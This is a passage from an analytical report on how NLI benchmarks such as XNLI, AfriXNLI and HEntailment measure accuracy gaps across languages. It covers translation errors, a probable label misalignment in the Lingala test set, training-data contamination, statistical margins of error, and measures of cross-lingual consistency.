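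The revision raised the Burmese accuracy of mDeBERTa, trained on English NLI, from 73.9% to 75.7%. The model's English accuracy was 87.2%, so the gap narrowed from 13.4 points to 11.5. XLM-R gained only 0.3 points, while an English model given machine translations of the Burmese gained 2.6. These modest gains were about as large as the best that Htet and Dras got from all their methods of adding training data.

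The corrected set still has flaws. The revisers, who were rating their own work, judged 52% of the final sentences perfect and another 40% unnatural but correct. About 6% lacked some details, 2% were wrong or misleading, and 0.8% made no sense, often because the English didn't either. Each pair contains two sentences, so if the flaws fall independently, around 17% of pairs contain at least one sentence with missing or wrong meaning, though many of those flaws won't affect the label.

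The Burmese results suggest that translation faults account for less than half of a typical accuracy gap when the original translators were reasonably competent. In XNLI's Urdu test set, they may account for half or more.

### The Lingala scores in AfriXNLI

A much more serious fault seems to have caused the chance-level scores for Lingala in AfriXNLI. Adelani and colleagues list results by language for five systems. With their best prompts, all five score between 31.5% and 33.5%, whether the input is the Lingala text or an English translation of it.

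GPT-4o does well in Lingala on the same project's knowledge and mathematics tests. The table compares Lingala with Luganda, another Bantu language, and with Ewe and Wolof.

| Language | Knowledge, GPT-4o (%) | Mathematics, GPT-4o (%) | AfriXNLI, GPT-4o (%) | AfriXNLI, AfroXLMR-76L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 61.0 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| Luganda | 52.8 | 51.6 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Wolof | 37.8 | 28.0 | 52.7 | 51.8 |
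| Ewe | 33.6 | 8.8 | 45.0 | 58.3 |

On the other two tests, GPT-4o scores much higher in Lingala than in Ewe or Wolof, but on NLI it scores much lower in Lingala than in either. AfroXLMR-76L was trained on Lingala text and does no better on Lingala NLI. An inability to read Lingala therefore can't explain the low NLI scores.

Lingala's low accuracy is unlikely to come from meaning lost in the extra step of translating from French, because the Ewe and Wolof translators also worked from French, and models score well above chance in both languages. Ordinary poor translation is also an unlikely explanation, because it would leave many pairs intact. Nearly every pair would have to lose its connection with its label to bring a model like AfroXLMR-76L down to 33.3%.

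The most likely cause is therefore a misalignment in the file, with either the labels in a different order from the pairs or the premises next to the wrong hypotheses. This is an inference from the scores, which a Lingala speaker could test by comparing a few dozen rows with the English originals. A confusion matrix would help distinguish the two faults, because a good model should still give a normal mix of answers if the labels are out of order, but should answer "neutral" to most pairs if the premises and hypotheses are mismatched.

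Averages should exclude Lingala until someone checks its test set. AfroBench-Lite includes it among 14 African languages, so a model that scored 89% in English and in the other 13 would still average only 85% across the 14, and no model could close that four-point gap.

### Tests written in the language itself

Writing the test in the target language avoids translation. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (November 2026), Keinan and Tsarfaty published such a test for Hebrew. They argue that translated text is often translationese, which is simpler and more literal than text originally written in the language. A Hebrew translation may keep English word order and use separate words for what Hebrew normally packs into one. If so, the translated test contains too little of what makes Hebrew hard for a model.

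Keinan and Tsarfaty didn't pay people to write new pairs. They converted five existing Hebrew datasets of questions, summaries and paraphrases into 173,460 NLI pairs, of which 12,613 form the test. The new set is called HEntailment. Each label has its own method:

- **Entailment.** The premise is a Hebrew passage, and the hypothesis is something the original dataset already guarantees, such as a summary of the passage, a paraphrase, or a question and its answer rewritten by a language model as a statement.
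- **Contradiction.** Software changes one detail of an entailed hypothesis, such as a name, a number or an adjective. A language model then discards changes that are ungrammatical or don't contradict the premise.
- **Neutral.** The hypothesis comes from a different document on a similar subject.

Two native speakers labelled 315 of the test pairs. They agreed on 84.5% of the pairs that both could label (kappa = 0.763). The table compares their answers, and those of two smaller commercial models, with the test's labels.

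| Judge | Macro-F1 | Entailment: correct | Neutral: correct | Contradiction: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.822 | 88% | 96% | 63% |
| Annotator 2 | 0.890 | 91% | 94% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.788 | 87% | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.728 | 95% | 80% | 46% |

Gemini scores close to the weaker annotator, and with 315 pairs the difference between them could be chance. Both models and Annotator 1 make most of their errors on contradictions, where some of the labels are disputable. In the paper's example, the premise gives Israel's inflation rate in 1952 as 66%, and the "contradiction" gives 66% as the rate in 1949. The premise doesn't rule out the same rate in 1949, so a careful reader could answer "neutral". Native tests, like translated ones, can have faulty labels.

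HEntailment does have an advantage over translated data in that its hypotheses reveal less about the correct label. Researchers measure this with a hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise. On a perfect test it would do no better than chance, 33.3%. But crowdworkers leave clues, such as using "no" and "never" when they write contradictions, and a hypothesis-only classifier reaches 72% on SNLI, the best-known English set. Keinan and Tsarfaty trained two such classifiers on each Hebrew set. The stronger one scored 57.8% on HebNLI, a translation of MultiNLI, and 42.4% on HEntailment. They had left out contradictions made by adding "not", because a classifier could identify almost all of them.

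The clues also survive translation into Basque. In Heredia and colleagues' translated set, the word for "no" makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictions and 0.33% of those in neutral hypotheses. In the 621 pairs written by Basque speakers who were told to avoid such habits, the figures are 0.45% and 0.37%. XLM-RoBERTa large scored 7.3 points lower on the native pairs than on the translated ones. Latxa, which had no NLI training to learn the clues from, scored 2.4 points higher on the native pairs.

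Translated tests can make the gap between languages look too small as well as too large. An encoder trained on NLI pairs can label many contradictions correctly just by detecting the Basque word for "no", which raises its Basque score towards its English one. Mistranslations lower the Basque score and widen the gap. Which effect is larger depends on the language, the translators and whether the model was trained on NLI pairs.

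Keinan and Tsarfaty also tested whether translated and native data are interchangeable. They trained six generative models on 15,000 pairs from HebNLI and tested them on HEntailment. The three weakest models improved by 0.01 to 0.19 in macro-F1, but the three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29. The share of neutral native pairs that the strong models labelled as contradictions rose from 2% to 3% before this training to 59% to 75% after it.

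Training on native data had mixed effects on scores for HebNLI, the translated test. Pairs made from two question-answering datasets or from paraphrases raised the score by 0.06 to 0.08 on average, while pairs from one of the summary datasets lowered it by 0.11. Training on HebNLI itself raised it by 0.20.

Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that neither kind of data can reliably replace the other. This is sound practical advice, but their experiment doesn't show that translation causes the poor transfer. In HEntailment, a neutral hypothesis comes from another document, while in HebNLI someone wrote it to go with the premise. A model trained on one kind of neutral pair may fail on the other in any language. Training on HebNLI also raised scores on LCHAIM, a second translated Hebrew test, by only 0.07, and training on LCHAIM lowered HebNLI scores by 0.03. To isolate the effect of translation, researchers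 could convert English question-answering and summary datasets into NLI pairs by the method used for HEntailment, translate them into Hebrew, and compare them with HEntailment.

Native tests make gaps between languages harder to measure. HEntailment, for example, has no English version with the same items, so a score of 0.788 in Hebrew can't be compared directly with an English score. Researchers could make comparisons fairer by having native speakers of each language label a sample of its test, then reporting how far a model falls short of those speakers.

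## Could memorised test items or small samples produce the gaps?

XNLI's test pairs have been on the public web since 2018, so a model may have learned from them during training, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can make the gap between two languages look larger or smaller than it is. When test sets are small, chance alone can also put two languages several points apart.

### How memorised pairs change a gap

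Suppose a model can label a share *a* of the pairs correctly by reading them, and it has memorised the answers to a share *m* of them. If the memorised pairs are no easier or harder than the rest,

measured accuracy = *a* + *m* × (1 − *a*)

A model that has memorised no test pairs might score 85% in English and 70% in Hausa, a gap of 15 points. If it had memorised 40% of the English pairs and no Hausa ones, its English score would rise to 91% and the gap would widen to 21 points. English would then no longer be a fair baseline, because 6 points of the gap would come from memorisation. If the model had memorised 40% of the pairs in both languages, its Hausa score would rise to 82% and the gap would narrow to 9 points. Memorisation raises the Hausa score more because the model makes more errors in Hausa without it.

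On AfriXNLI, the greater risk for most languages is that memorised test items widen the gap, because the English, French and Swahili pairs were public six years before the other translations.

### The August 2026 audit of AfriXNLI

In August 2026, Ogunade compared AfriXNLI's 1,050 English pairs with XNLI and found 1,047 of them there word for word. A model trained on XNLI's development or test pairs has therefore also trained on part of AfriXNLI.

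Ogunade then ran three encoders that other developers had trained on NLI. The table gives each model's accuracy on AfriXNLI's development pairs, then on its test pairs.

| Model | English, dev → test (%) | French, dev → test (%) | Swahili, dev → test (%) | 15 other African languages, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7 → 76.0 | 92.7 → 72.0 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 41.0 |
| mDeBERTa-base | 100 → 89.0 | 99.8 → 86.7 | 99.3 → 74.2 | 54.5 |
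| XLM-R-large | 99.8 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 97.8 | 52.3 |

XNLI's development and test sets contain the same kind of pair, so a model that has seen neither should score about the same on both. MiniLM and mDeBERTa score 11 to 27 points lower on the test pairs than on the development pairs, which fits their developers' statements that they trained the models on the development data. XLM-R-large scores no lower on the test pairs and gets every English one right.

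Memorised pairs can hide nearly all of a gap. With mDeBERTa, English is 14.8 points ahead of Swahili on the test pairs but only 0.7 points ahead on the memorised development pairs.

Ogunade considers it established that the test sets overlap and that MiniLM and mDeBERTa were exposed to the development pairs. Ogunade only infers XLM-R-large's exposure to the test pairs from its scores, because the model's description mentions only NLI data in 15 languages. The training notes on the same web page, Hugging Face's *xlm-roberta-large-xnli*, confirm the exposure. The developer trained the model on MultiNLI and on XNLI's development and test sets, then trained it further on XNLI pairs with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another. This training also explains the 97.8% in Swahili.

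For comparison, PyText's *XLM-R* lists 88.7% in English and 75.9% in Swahili for the same base model trained on the official training pairs and their translations. Contamination therefore seems to have cut the gap between English and Swahili from about 13 points to 2. It widened the gap between English and the other 15 African languages, which is 47.7 points with the contaminated English score but would be about 36 with an English score of 88.7%.

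Memorised pairs might also help a model with translations of those pairs that it has never seen. XLM-R-large's biggest leads over mDeBERTa are in Amharic (14.5 points), Oromo (12.7), Xhosa (8.7) and Hausa (8.0). These four and Swahili are the only African languages in AfriXNLI that XLM-R's original training text covered. XLM-R-large may have matched the translations to pairs it had memorised, but it may also handle those languages better because it is larger.

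All three models are small encoders, with 118 to 560 million parameters, trained specifically on NLI. A large language model whose training data includes the XNLI file once or twice among trillions of words would probably memorise much less of it, so these scores don't show how much contamination affects a model like GPT-4o.

### XNLI in the training data of large language models

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about larger models. It tests whether a model rates a dataset's items as more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. A model trained on the published file may do so because it has learned which item follows which, but a model not trained on it should rate the two orders about equally probable. The researchers took 5,000 items from each dataset, spread across its languages, and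 compared the published order with hundreds of random ones.

All seven models tested showed signs of having trained on XNLI. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with Aya 23 8B. Three older models, including Llama 2 7B, had shown no such signs in a smaller run of the same test. The base versions showed these signs too, so the XNLI pairs probably entered the training data with the general web text, before instruction tuning.

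The method detects whether a model has seen a dataset, but not how much of it, in which languages, or how much this raised its score. It could also give false alarms on XNLI, which has three hypotheses for each premise. If the file lists those three pairs together, the published order is easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for a model that has never seen the dataset. The older models' results count against false alarms as the explanation, though a smaller test could have missed the effect.

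The order test can also miss contamination. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained copies of two models on other test sets, either in English or translated into one of seven languages. The order test detected contamination in two of the six copies trained on the English items and one of the 42 trained on translations.

Yet the translated items did raise English scores. LLaMA 3 8B went from 63.8% to 80.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after training on a Spanish translation of it, but only to 65.3% after training on a German one. The effect was inconsistent on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, where half of the 14 copies trained on translations scored lower than the original models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) found a similar leak from Arabic into English in four more models.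 Both studies tested leaks into English. For an AfriXNLI score in Yoruba, the relevant leak would be from English into a language the model knows less well.

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised items in each language separately. They showed seven recent models a test item alongside four slightly reworded copies and asked which was the original. On AfriMGSM, the mathematics test from the same project as AfriXNLI, the models picked the original 45.7% of the time in English and 15.3% in the other languages, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

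Models seem to have memorised the English items but not the translations, which would widen a gap. But GPT-4.1 wrote the reworded copies, and in some low-resource languages they were almost identical to the original, so even a model that had memorised the original could not have picked it out reliably. Uppadhyay and colleagues didn't run this test on XNLI. They found that 20 of 23 recent model releases came with no contamination analysis.

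GPT-4o's scores on AfriXNLI are some indirect evidence that it did not memorise XNLI's Swahili pairs. If it had, its score in Swahili should be clearly higher than in the African languages that XNLI lacks, as XLM-R-large's is. Instead, GPT-4o scores 71.5% in Swahili, lower than in Hausa, Xhosa, Amharic and Sesotho.

The evidence on whether GPT-4o memorised the English test items is mixed. Its 89.2% accuracy in English isn't suspiciously high, since it is only one point above that of AfroXLMR-76L, which learned from ordinary training pairs. But GPT-4o lost far more accuracy than AfroXLMR-76L when machine-translated English replaced the original. Memorising the original wording would have that effect, but GPT-4o may instead handle clumsy English badly. If GPT-4o's English accuracy without memorisation were no better than its 82.3% in French, memorisation would explain about 7 of the 25 points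 in its average gap between English and African languages.

### What "zero-shot" means after instruction tuning

Developers can also teach a model NLI without showing it any test items. XNLI's training pairs are public in all 15 languages, and any of them could go into the instruction-tuning data. This would give the model solved examples of the task, perhaps in the language of the test, though it wouldn't be contamination.

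*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) uses "zero-shot" in another sense. It trained two families of models, BLOOMZ and mT0, on a large collection of tasks rewritten as prompts, and its zero-shot results are those on tasks held out of that collection. This is a stronger claim than saying that the prompt contains no solved examples. A prompt can correctly be called zero-shot in that weaker sense even if the model trained on 400,000 NLI pairs or on the test itself.

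Even documented training data can include a test set. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines a version of BLOOMZ whose instruction data contain FLORES, a widely used translation test, and finds that the model can reproduce memorised translations even when the input has changed considerably.

Including NLI pairs in the training data probably matters a good deal. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) tuned Llama 2 on general instructions in several languages and found no measurable gain on XNLI. By contrast, training on English NLI pairs seems to have raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 15 points. Two models with equal knowledge of Swahili could therefore get quite different "zero-shot" scores because only one had been trained on the task. The gap between languages would also change if the training pairs covered only some languages.

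### The error in a single score

Even a model that has never seen the pairs has some luck in which ones the test happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the true accuracy is *p*, the variance of one answer is *p* × (1 − *p*), and the standard error of the average over *n* independent answers is

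standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an accuracy of 65% on AfriXNLI's 600 test pairs, this is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 600) = 0.0195, or 1.95 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 3.8 points, so it runs from 61.2% to 68.8%. The margin depends on the number of pairs:

| Test pairs | 95% margin at 65% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.2 |
| 250 | ±5.9 |
| 334 | ±5.1 |
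| 600 | ±3.8 |
| 5,010 (full XNLI test) | ±1.3 |

Errors of this size can't produce the main gaps on AfriXNLI. GPT-4o's smallest gap in an African language is 14 points, in Hausa, with an interval of roughly 10 to 18 points. But the order of the languages below Hausa could easily be due to chance, since six of them score between 71.2% and 72.0%.

A model can also answer the same pair differently on a second run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from the noise that comes from the choice of items. Researchers can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each pair, or avoid it by using the probabilities the model gives to the labels. Only more test pairs reduce the noise from the choice of items.

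### Comparing two languages on the same pairs

Checking whether two languages' confidence intervals overlap wastes information when the tests contain the same sentence pairs, because a pair that is hard in one language is usually hard in the other. If the sample happens to include many hard pairs, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little.

The table uses invented results for a model that scores 68% in language A and 63% in language B.

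| | Right in B | Wrong in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 330 | 78 | 408 |
| Wrong in A | 48 | 144 | 192 |
| Total | 378 | 222 | 600 |

If the two scores came from separate sets of 600 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval would run from −0.4 to 10.4 points, so the model might be equally accurate in both languages.

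In a paired comparison, the 474 pairs with the same result in both languages add nothing to the difference. It comes from the other 126, of which 78 favour A and 48 favour B:

difference = (78 − 48) ÷ 600 = 5 points

standard error = √(78 + 48 − (78 − 48)² ÷ 600) ÷ 600 = 1.9 points

With the same model and scores, the interval is now 1.4 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. Published accuracy tables don't contain the counts needed for this calculation, so researchers have to release the model's answer to each pair.

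Shared items have the opposite effect on an average over languages, making it less precise. GPT-4o's 64.3% average on AfriXNLI covers 9,600 answers in 16 African languages. Treating those answers as independent would give a margin of error of about one point, but they come from only 600 different items, and an unlucky selection affects every language at once. Miller treats all the translations of one question as a single cluster. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

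### When the claim is about languages in general

Clustering by item still treats the list of languages as fixed, which is fine for claims about the languages tested. But many papers draw conclusions about African or low-resource languages in general, and for those claims the languages tested are a sample.

Ogunade's audit compares mDeBERTa and XLM-R-large on the 15 African languages that XNLI lacks and finds mDeBERTa ahead by 2.2 points. It estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time.

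| What the bootstrap redraws | 95% interval for mDeBERTa's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| The 9,000 sentence pairs | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| The languages, then pairs within each | −3.5 to 8.3 |

mDeBERTa looks reliably better when only the pairs are resampled, but resampling the languages as well leaves it unclear which model is ahead, because the results range from mDeBERTa leading by 22 points in Igbo to trailing by 14.5 in Amharic. The 15 differences have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 3 points (11.8/√15). Collecting more pairs in the same languages would hardly reduce it.

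Other tasks show the same pattern. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on questions about short passages in several languages. Each model's scores varied more between languages (a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points) than between repeated tests in the same language (about 1 point). In a second experiment, on finding names in text, 13 of 15 differences between models were statistically significant over a fixed list of 61 datasets. Only eight of the 15 were significant with random selections of ten datasets, partly because the sample was smaller.

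The gap between English and African languages remains under this stricter treatment. Without Lingala, whose test items are probably faulty, GPT-4o averages 66.4% over 15 African languages, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Treating each language as one observation gives a gap of about 23 points, with an interval of roughly 18 to 28. This still assumes that the 15 are like a random sample of African languages, but the project needed languages with available translators.

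### Do small samples overstate accuracy?

Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, argue that small test sets systematically overstate accuracy. They drew random samples of 50 to 500 pairs from AfriXNLI's test sets in 16 languages and scored two encoders on each sample. Accuracy often fell as the samples grew; XLM-R-large, for example, scored 35.3% with 50 Yoruba pairs and 28.9% with 500. The researchers attribute the overstatement to small samples having too few hard, neutral or ambiguous pairs.

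Random sampling can't make small samples easier on average, because every pair has the same chance of being chosen. The average score over all possible samples of 50 equals the score on the full 600, although an individual sample can be too easy or too hard.

Accuracy was lower on 500 pairs than on 50 in 28 of the 32 combinations of language and model, which still needs explaining. The number of draws was probably very small, since nearly all the averages for 50 pairs are multiples of two-thirds of a point, as three draws would give. An average of three such draws has a standard error of nearly 4 points at this level of accuracy, so the fall in Yoruba isn't surprising by itself.

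The 28 falls may also not be independent. AfriXNLI has the same items in every language, so if the software drew the same rows each time, one lucky selection would raise the small-sample scores in many languages at once. This would be especially true of the second encoder, AfroXLM-R Large, whose accuracy fell in all 16 languages. Its accuracy on 500 pairs is about 33% and its F1 scores are mostly between 0.16 and 0.22, close to what a model would get by giving every pair the same label. If it does this, its score on a sample would depend mainly on how many of the pairs had that label.

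Neither encoder's scores seem to measure NLI ability. Tiwari and colleagues report 33.1% in Swahili for what appears to be the same XLM-R-large checkpoint that scored 97.8% in Ogunade's audit. Mismatched label numbering would explain the difference. The checkpoint numbers contradiction 0 and entailment 2, while AfriXNLI does the reverse. If software compares the numbers without converting them, the only correct answers it counts are the neutral ones, so a nearly perfect model scores about a third. The mismatch would also explain the 24.9% in Shona, which is too far below chance to come from guessing.

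The study's estimates of how many pairs a test needs have a different flaw, which is that Tiwari and colleagues drew every sample from the same 600 pairs. They looked for the sample size beyond which average accuracy moved by no more than half a point, and usually found it between 200 and 450 pairs. But any two samples of 500 from that pool must share at least 400 pairs, so their scores agree closely even if the pool is unrepresentative. At an accuracy of one third, the spread between such samples should be about 0.9 points, whereas 500 fresh pairs would have a standard error of 2.1 points. Estimating an accuracy of 65% to within half a point, with 95% confidence, would take about 35,000 independent pairs.

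Small samples do overstate accuracy when researchers use them to pick the best of several prompts and then report the winning score.

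## What do equal or unequal scores say about generalisation across languages?

Cross-lingual generalisation means applying in one language an ability learned in another. A model generalises if, for example, it learns from English text that someone who doesn't have to stay is free to leave, and then labels the same pair correctly in Swahili. Equal NLI scores in the two languages look like good evidence of this, but a model could reach them in three ways:

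- It represents Swahili and English sentences with the same meaning in much the same way, so one set of inference skills serves both languages.
- It translates the Swahili into English, in writing or internally, and draws the inference there.
- It learned to draw inferences in Swahili separately, from Swahili text and perhaps Swahili NLI pairs.

A model could score equally in English and Swahili because it uses a shared representation or translates internally, so that ability learned in English carries over to Swahili. It could also have learned the task separately in each language, with nothing carrying over. This is a realistic possibility because XNLI's training pairs are public in Swahili. The English-like activity that researchers find in some models' middle layers would fit either a shared representation or internal translation.

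Accuracy scores in English and Swahili can't show whether developers who taught a model a new kind of inference in English only would also improve its inference in Swahili. They would if the model used a shared representation for both languages, or if it translated between them and kept the important wording. If it had learned inference separately in each language, its performance in Swahili would stay the same.

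### Two scores of 80%

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pairs correctly in English and 80 of the same 100 in Swahili. If it makes its 20 errors on the same pairs in both languages, it is right in both on 80. If it never makes an error on the same pair twice, it is right in both on only 60. In general,

smallest overlap = English accuracy + Swahili accuracy − 100%

largest overlap = the lower of the two accuracies

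(The smallest overlap is zero if the first formula gives a negative number.)

| | Errors never coincide | Errors unrelated | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Right in one language only | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Wrong in both languages | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The accuracy gap is zero in all three columns. In the first column, however, switching the language changes whether the model answers correctly on 40 pairs, which would be odd if it used the same representation for both languages.

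If a model misses many of the same sentence pairs in two languages, that is only limited evidence that it generalises across them, because some pairs are hard in any language. Two unrelated models would also tend to miss the same pairs, even if both read only English. The overlap in errors between languages is therefore most informative when compared with the overlap between two separately trained models of similar accuracy.

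### How often models give the same answer

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same item in two languages, whether right or wrong. Researchers calculate it in several ways. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts matching answers. *BenchMAX* (2025) counts items that a model gets right in both languages or wrong in both, even if the wrong answers differ. *MultiLoKo* (2025) takes the items a model gets right in at least one of the two languages and reports the share it gets right in both.

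*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the items a model gets right in English and reports the share it also gets right in the other language. This measure gives a model no credit for items it gets wrong in both languages.

These formulas give different results for the same answers. Suppose the model above is right in both languages on 70 pairs, right in only one on 20, and wrong in both on 10, and that it gives the same wrong label in both languages on six of those 10.

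| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer (Han and colleagues) | (70 + 6) ÷ 100 | 76% |
| Right in both or wrong in both (*BenchMAX*) | (70 + 10) ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Right in both, of those right in either (*MultiLoKo*) | 70 ÷ 90 | 78% |
| Right in both, of those right in English (*Fair Fact-Checking*) | 70 ÷ 80 | 88% |

Published consistency figures are hard to compare because they come from different tasks and different formulas. *BenchMAX* reports consistency above 75% on most tasks for two strong models, while *MultiLoKo* reports less than 50% for even the best models on questions about local knowledge.

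Higher accuracy by itself raises consistency, since two correct answers always match. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares methods separately on items where both answers, only one or neither is correct.

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) measured consistency on XNLI directly. They had GPT-3.5 translate the English pairs and the instruction into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, then compared its labels in each language with its labels in English. Consistency was as low as 51.2% in German. They then translated only the instruction or only the sentences, and also reworded each in English.

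| Version compared with the original English | Only the instruction changed (%) | Only the sentences changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 64.0 | 86.7 |
| German | 57.9 | 88.5 |
| Italian | 60.9 | 88.9 |
| Dutch | 77.9 | 88.6 |
| Swedish | 82.4 | 88.6 |

With the instruction kept in English, GPT-3.5 gave the same label to about 89% of pairs in all four languages. Rewording the instruction within English changed more labels than translating the sentences did. Most of the inconsistency in German therefore came from the instruction, which included translated label words, and is weak evidence of how GPT-3.5 handles German sentences. Unclear label words might also explain an earlier result in *Separating form and meaning* (2023), where the model often switched between entailment and contradiction from one language to another.

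Ohmer and colleagues argue that a shared wrong answer is better evidence of a common representation than a shared right one, because a model is unlikely to learn the same mistake separately in two languages. This argument works well for questions with many possible wrong answers, such as the name of an Olympic medallist. In NLI there are only two wrong labels, so two unrelated errors on the same item match half the time. Some official labels are also disputable, and a model that reads both languages well would give the same "wrong" answer to those sentence pairs however it had learned the languages.

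The widest NLI measurements come from Han and colleagues, who had GPT-4o translate MultiNLI pairs into 60 other languages and checked the quality automatically. The last column below estimates how often a model's labels would match across the two languages if its errors in them were unrelated.

| Model | English accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Same label as in English (%) | Expected if errors were unrelated (%) |
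|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 69.8 | 79.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.4 | 32.7 | 92.6 | 33.3 |

Qwen3-14B has an accuracy gap of less than one point, yet it gives a fifth of the pairs a different label than it gives them in English. GPT-4o has a gap of 11 points and makes more errors than Qwen3-14B outside English, but it matches its own English labels at least as often. The comparison is rough because the Qwen and Gemma models had ten solved examples in the prompt, while GPT-4o was tested under a different procedure.

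Gemma 3 1B has the highest consistency in the table, but its accuracy is at chance. It must be giving nearly every pair the same label, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy.

Consistency also varies a lot between languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B's answers to commonsense questions were 73.8% consistent with its English answers in Spanish, but 39.5% in Swahili. Lower accuracy in Swahili could account for much of that difference.

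*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) tested models in ten languages on a task close to NLI, in which the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 52.9% accuracy. When it was right in one language, it was also right in a second language 66.3% of the time, and when it was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer in the second language 38.5% of the time. If its answers in different languages were unrelated, these figures would be about 53% and 16%. Some of the excess must come from passages that are easy in every language and wrong continuations that are tempting in every language, but probably not all of it.

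### A premise in one language and a hypothesis in another

Mixed-language pairs test generalisation across languages more directly. To compare a French premise with a German hypothesis, a model has to connect the two languages somehow, so separate skills in each would not be enough.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, built an inference test from logical templates. "All A are B" entails "Some A are B" and contradicts "No A are B", while "Some A are B" is neutral towards "Some A are C". They used software to fill in nouns such as "doctors" and "animals" and to translate the English sentences into Arabic, French, German, Hindi and Swahili. They tested all 36 combinations of premise and hypothesis language, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each and no solved examples in the prompts.

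The table gives results for five of the six models. The mixed-language columns cover the 30 combinations of two different languages.

| Model | English only (%) | Mixed languages, average (%) | Mixed languages, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-9B | 65 | 51.2 | 41.3–67.0 |
| Phi-4 | 43 | 36.7 | 32.2–42.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 30 | 30.8 | 29.0–32.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 29 | 34.5 | 29.5–42.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 17 | 34.2 | 24.8–43.2 |

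The sixth model, Qwen3-7B, averaged 31.5% on mixed pairs. Abdaljalil and colleagues concluded that mixing languages does no harm and can even help, perhaps because translation varies the wording in a useful way. They cited Gemma-7B, which rose from 17.0% on English pairs to 32.9% with an English premise and a Hindi hypothesis.

But 32.9% is no better than guessing. A score of 17% on a balanced test is so far below chance that the model was probably giving unreadable replies or confusing the labels, and any change that disrupted either pattern would have raised its score. The two models that clearly beat chance in English both did worse on mixed pairs, although part of that drop comes from the other languages being harder for them.

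The 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, reports the same mixed-language scores but interprets them much more cautiously. It warns that several models scored near chance, and that the apparent gains may come from the prompt, the translations, how software extracted the answers, or a preference for certain labels. It treats the test as a way to find where models fail rather than as evidence that they can reason.

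Even Fanar-9B's best result, 67.0% with a German premise and a French hypothesis, doesn't show that it related the hypothesis to the premise. In the templates, every hypothesis that begins with "No" is a contradiction. A model that answered "contradiction" to those and "entailment" to everything else would score 66.7% without using the premise.

Some labels may also be wrong. One sample pair, labelled neutral, has the premise "All monkeys are organisms" and the hypothesis "Some organisms are monkeys". If "All A are B" entails "Some A are B", as the test assumes, then the premise also entails this hypothesis.

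The design is still good, but it needs hypotheses that don't reveal the label and models that do well when both sentences are in the same language.

### Low scores and unread sentences

A low score is no better as proof that generalisation failed. Suppose a model understands a share *r* of the pairs in a language, labels those as accurately as English ones, and guesses the rest:

accuracy = *r* × English accuracy + (1 − *r*) × 33.3%

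Putting this into the formula for retained accuracy gives exactly *r*. GPT-4o's retained accuracy in Wolof is 35%, the score it would get if it understood 35% of the pairs and applied its inference skills to them as well as it does in English. It could also get that score if it understood every pair but applied those skills badly. The low score therefore shows that GPT-4o lacks some ability in Wolof, but not that inference learned in English fails to transfer.

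This effect can be large. Giving Qwen3-4B the English version of each mathematics question removed most of its accuracy gap in Swahili.

Researchers could test generalisation more fairly by counting only the sentence pairs that a model labels correctly in English and can translate accurately from the other language. Errors on those pairs would be unlikely to come from misunderstanding the text. However, this selection would favour easy sentences, so the result would be an upper estimate of how well the model generalises.

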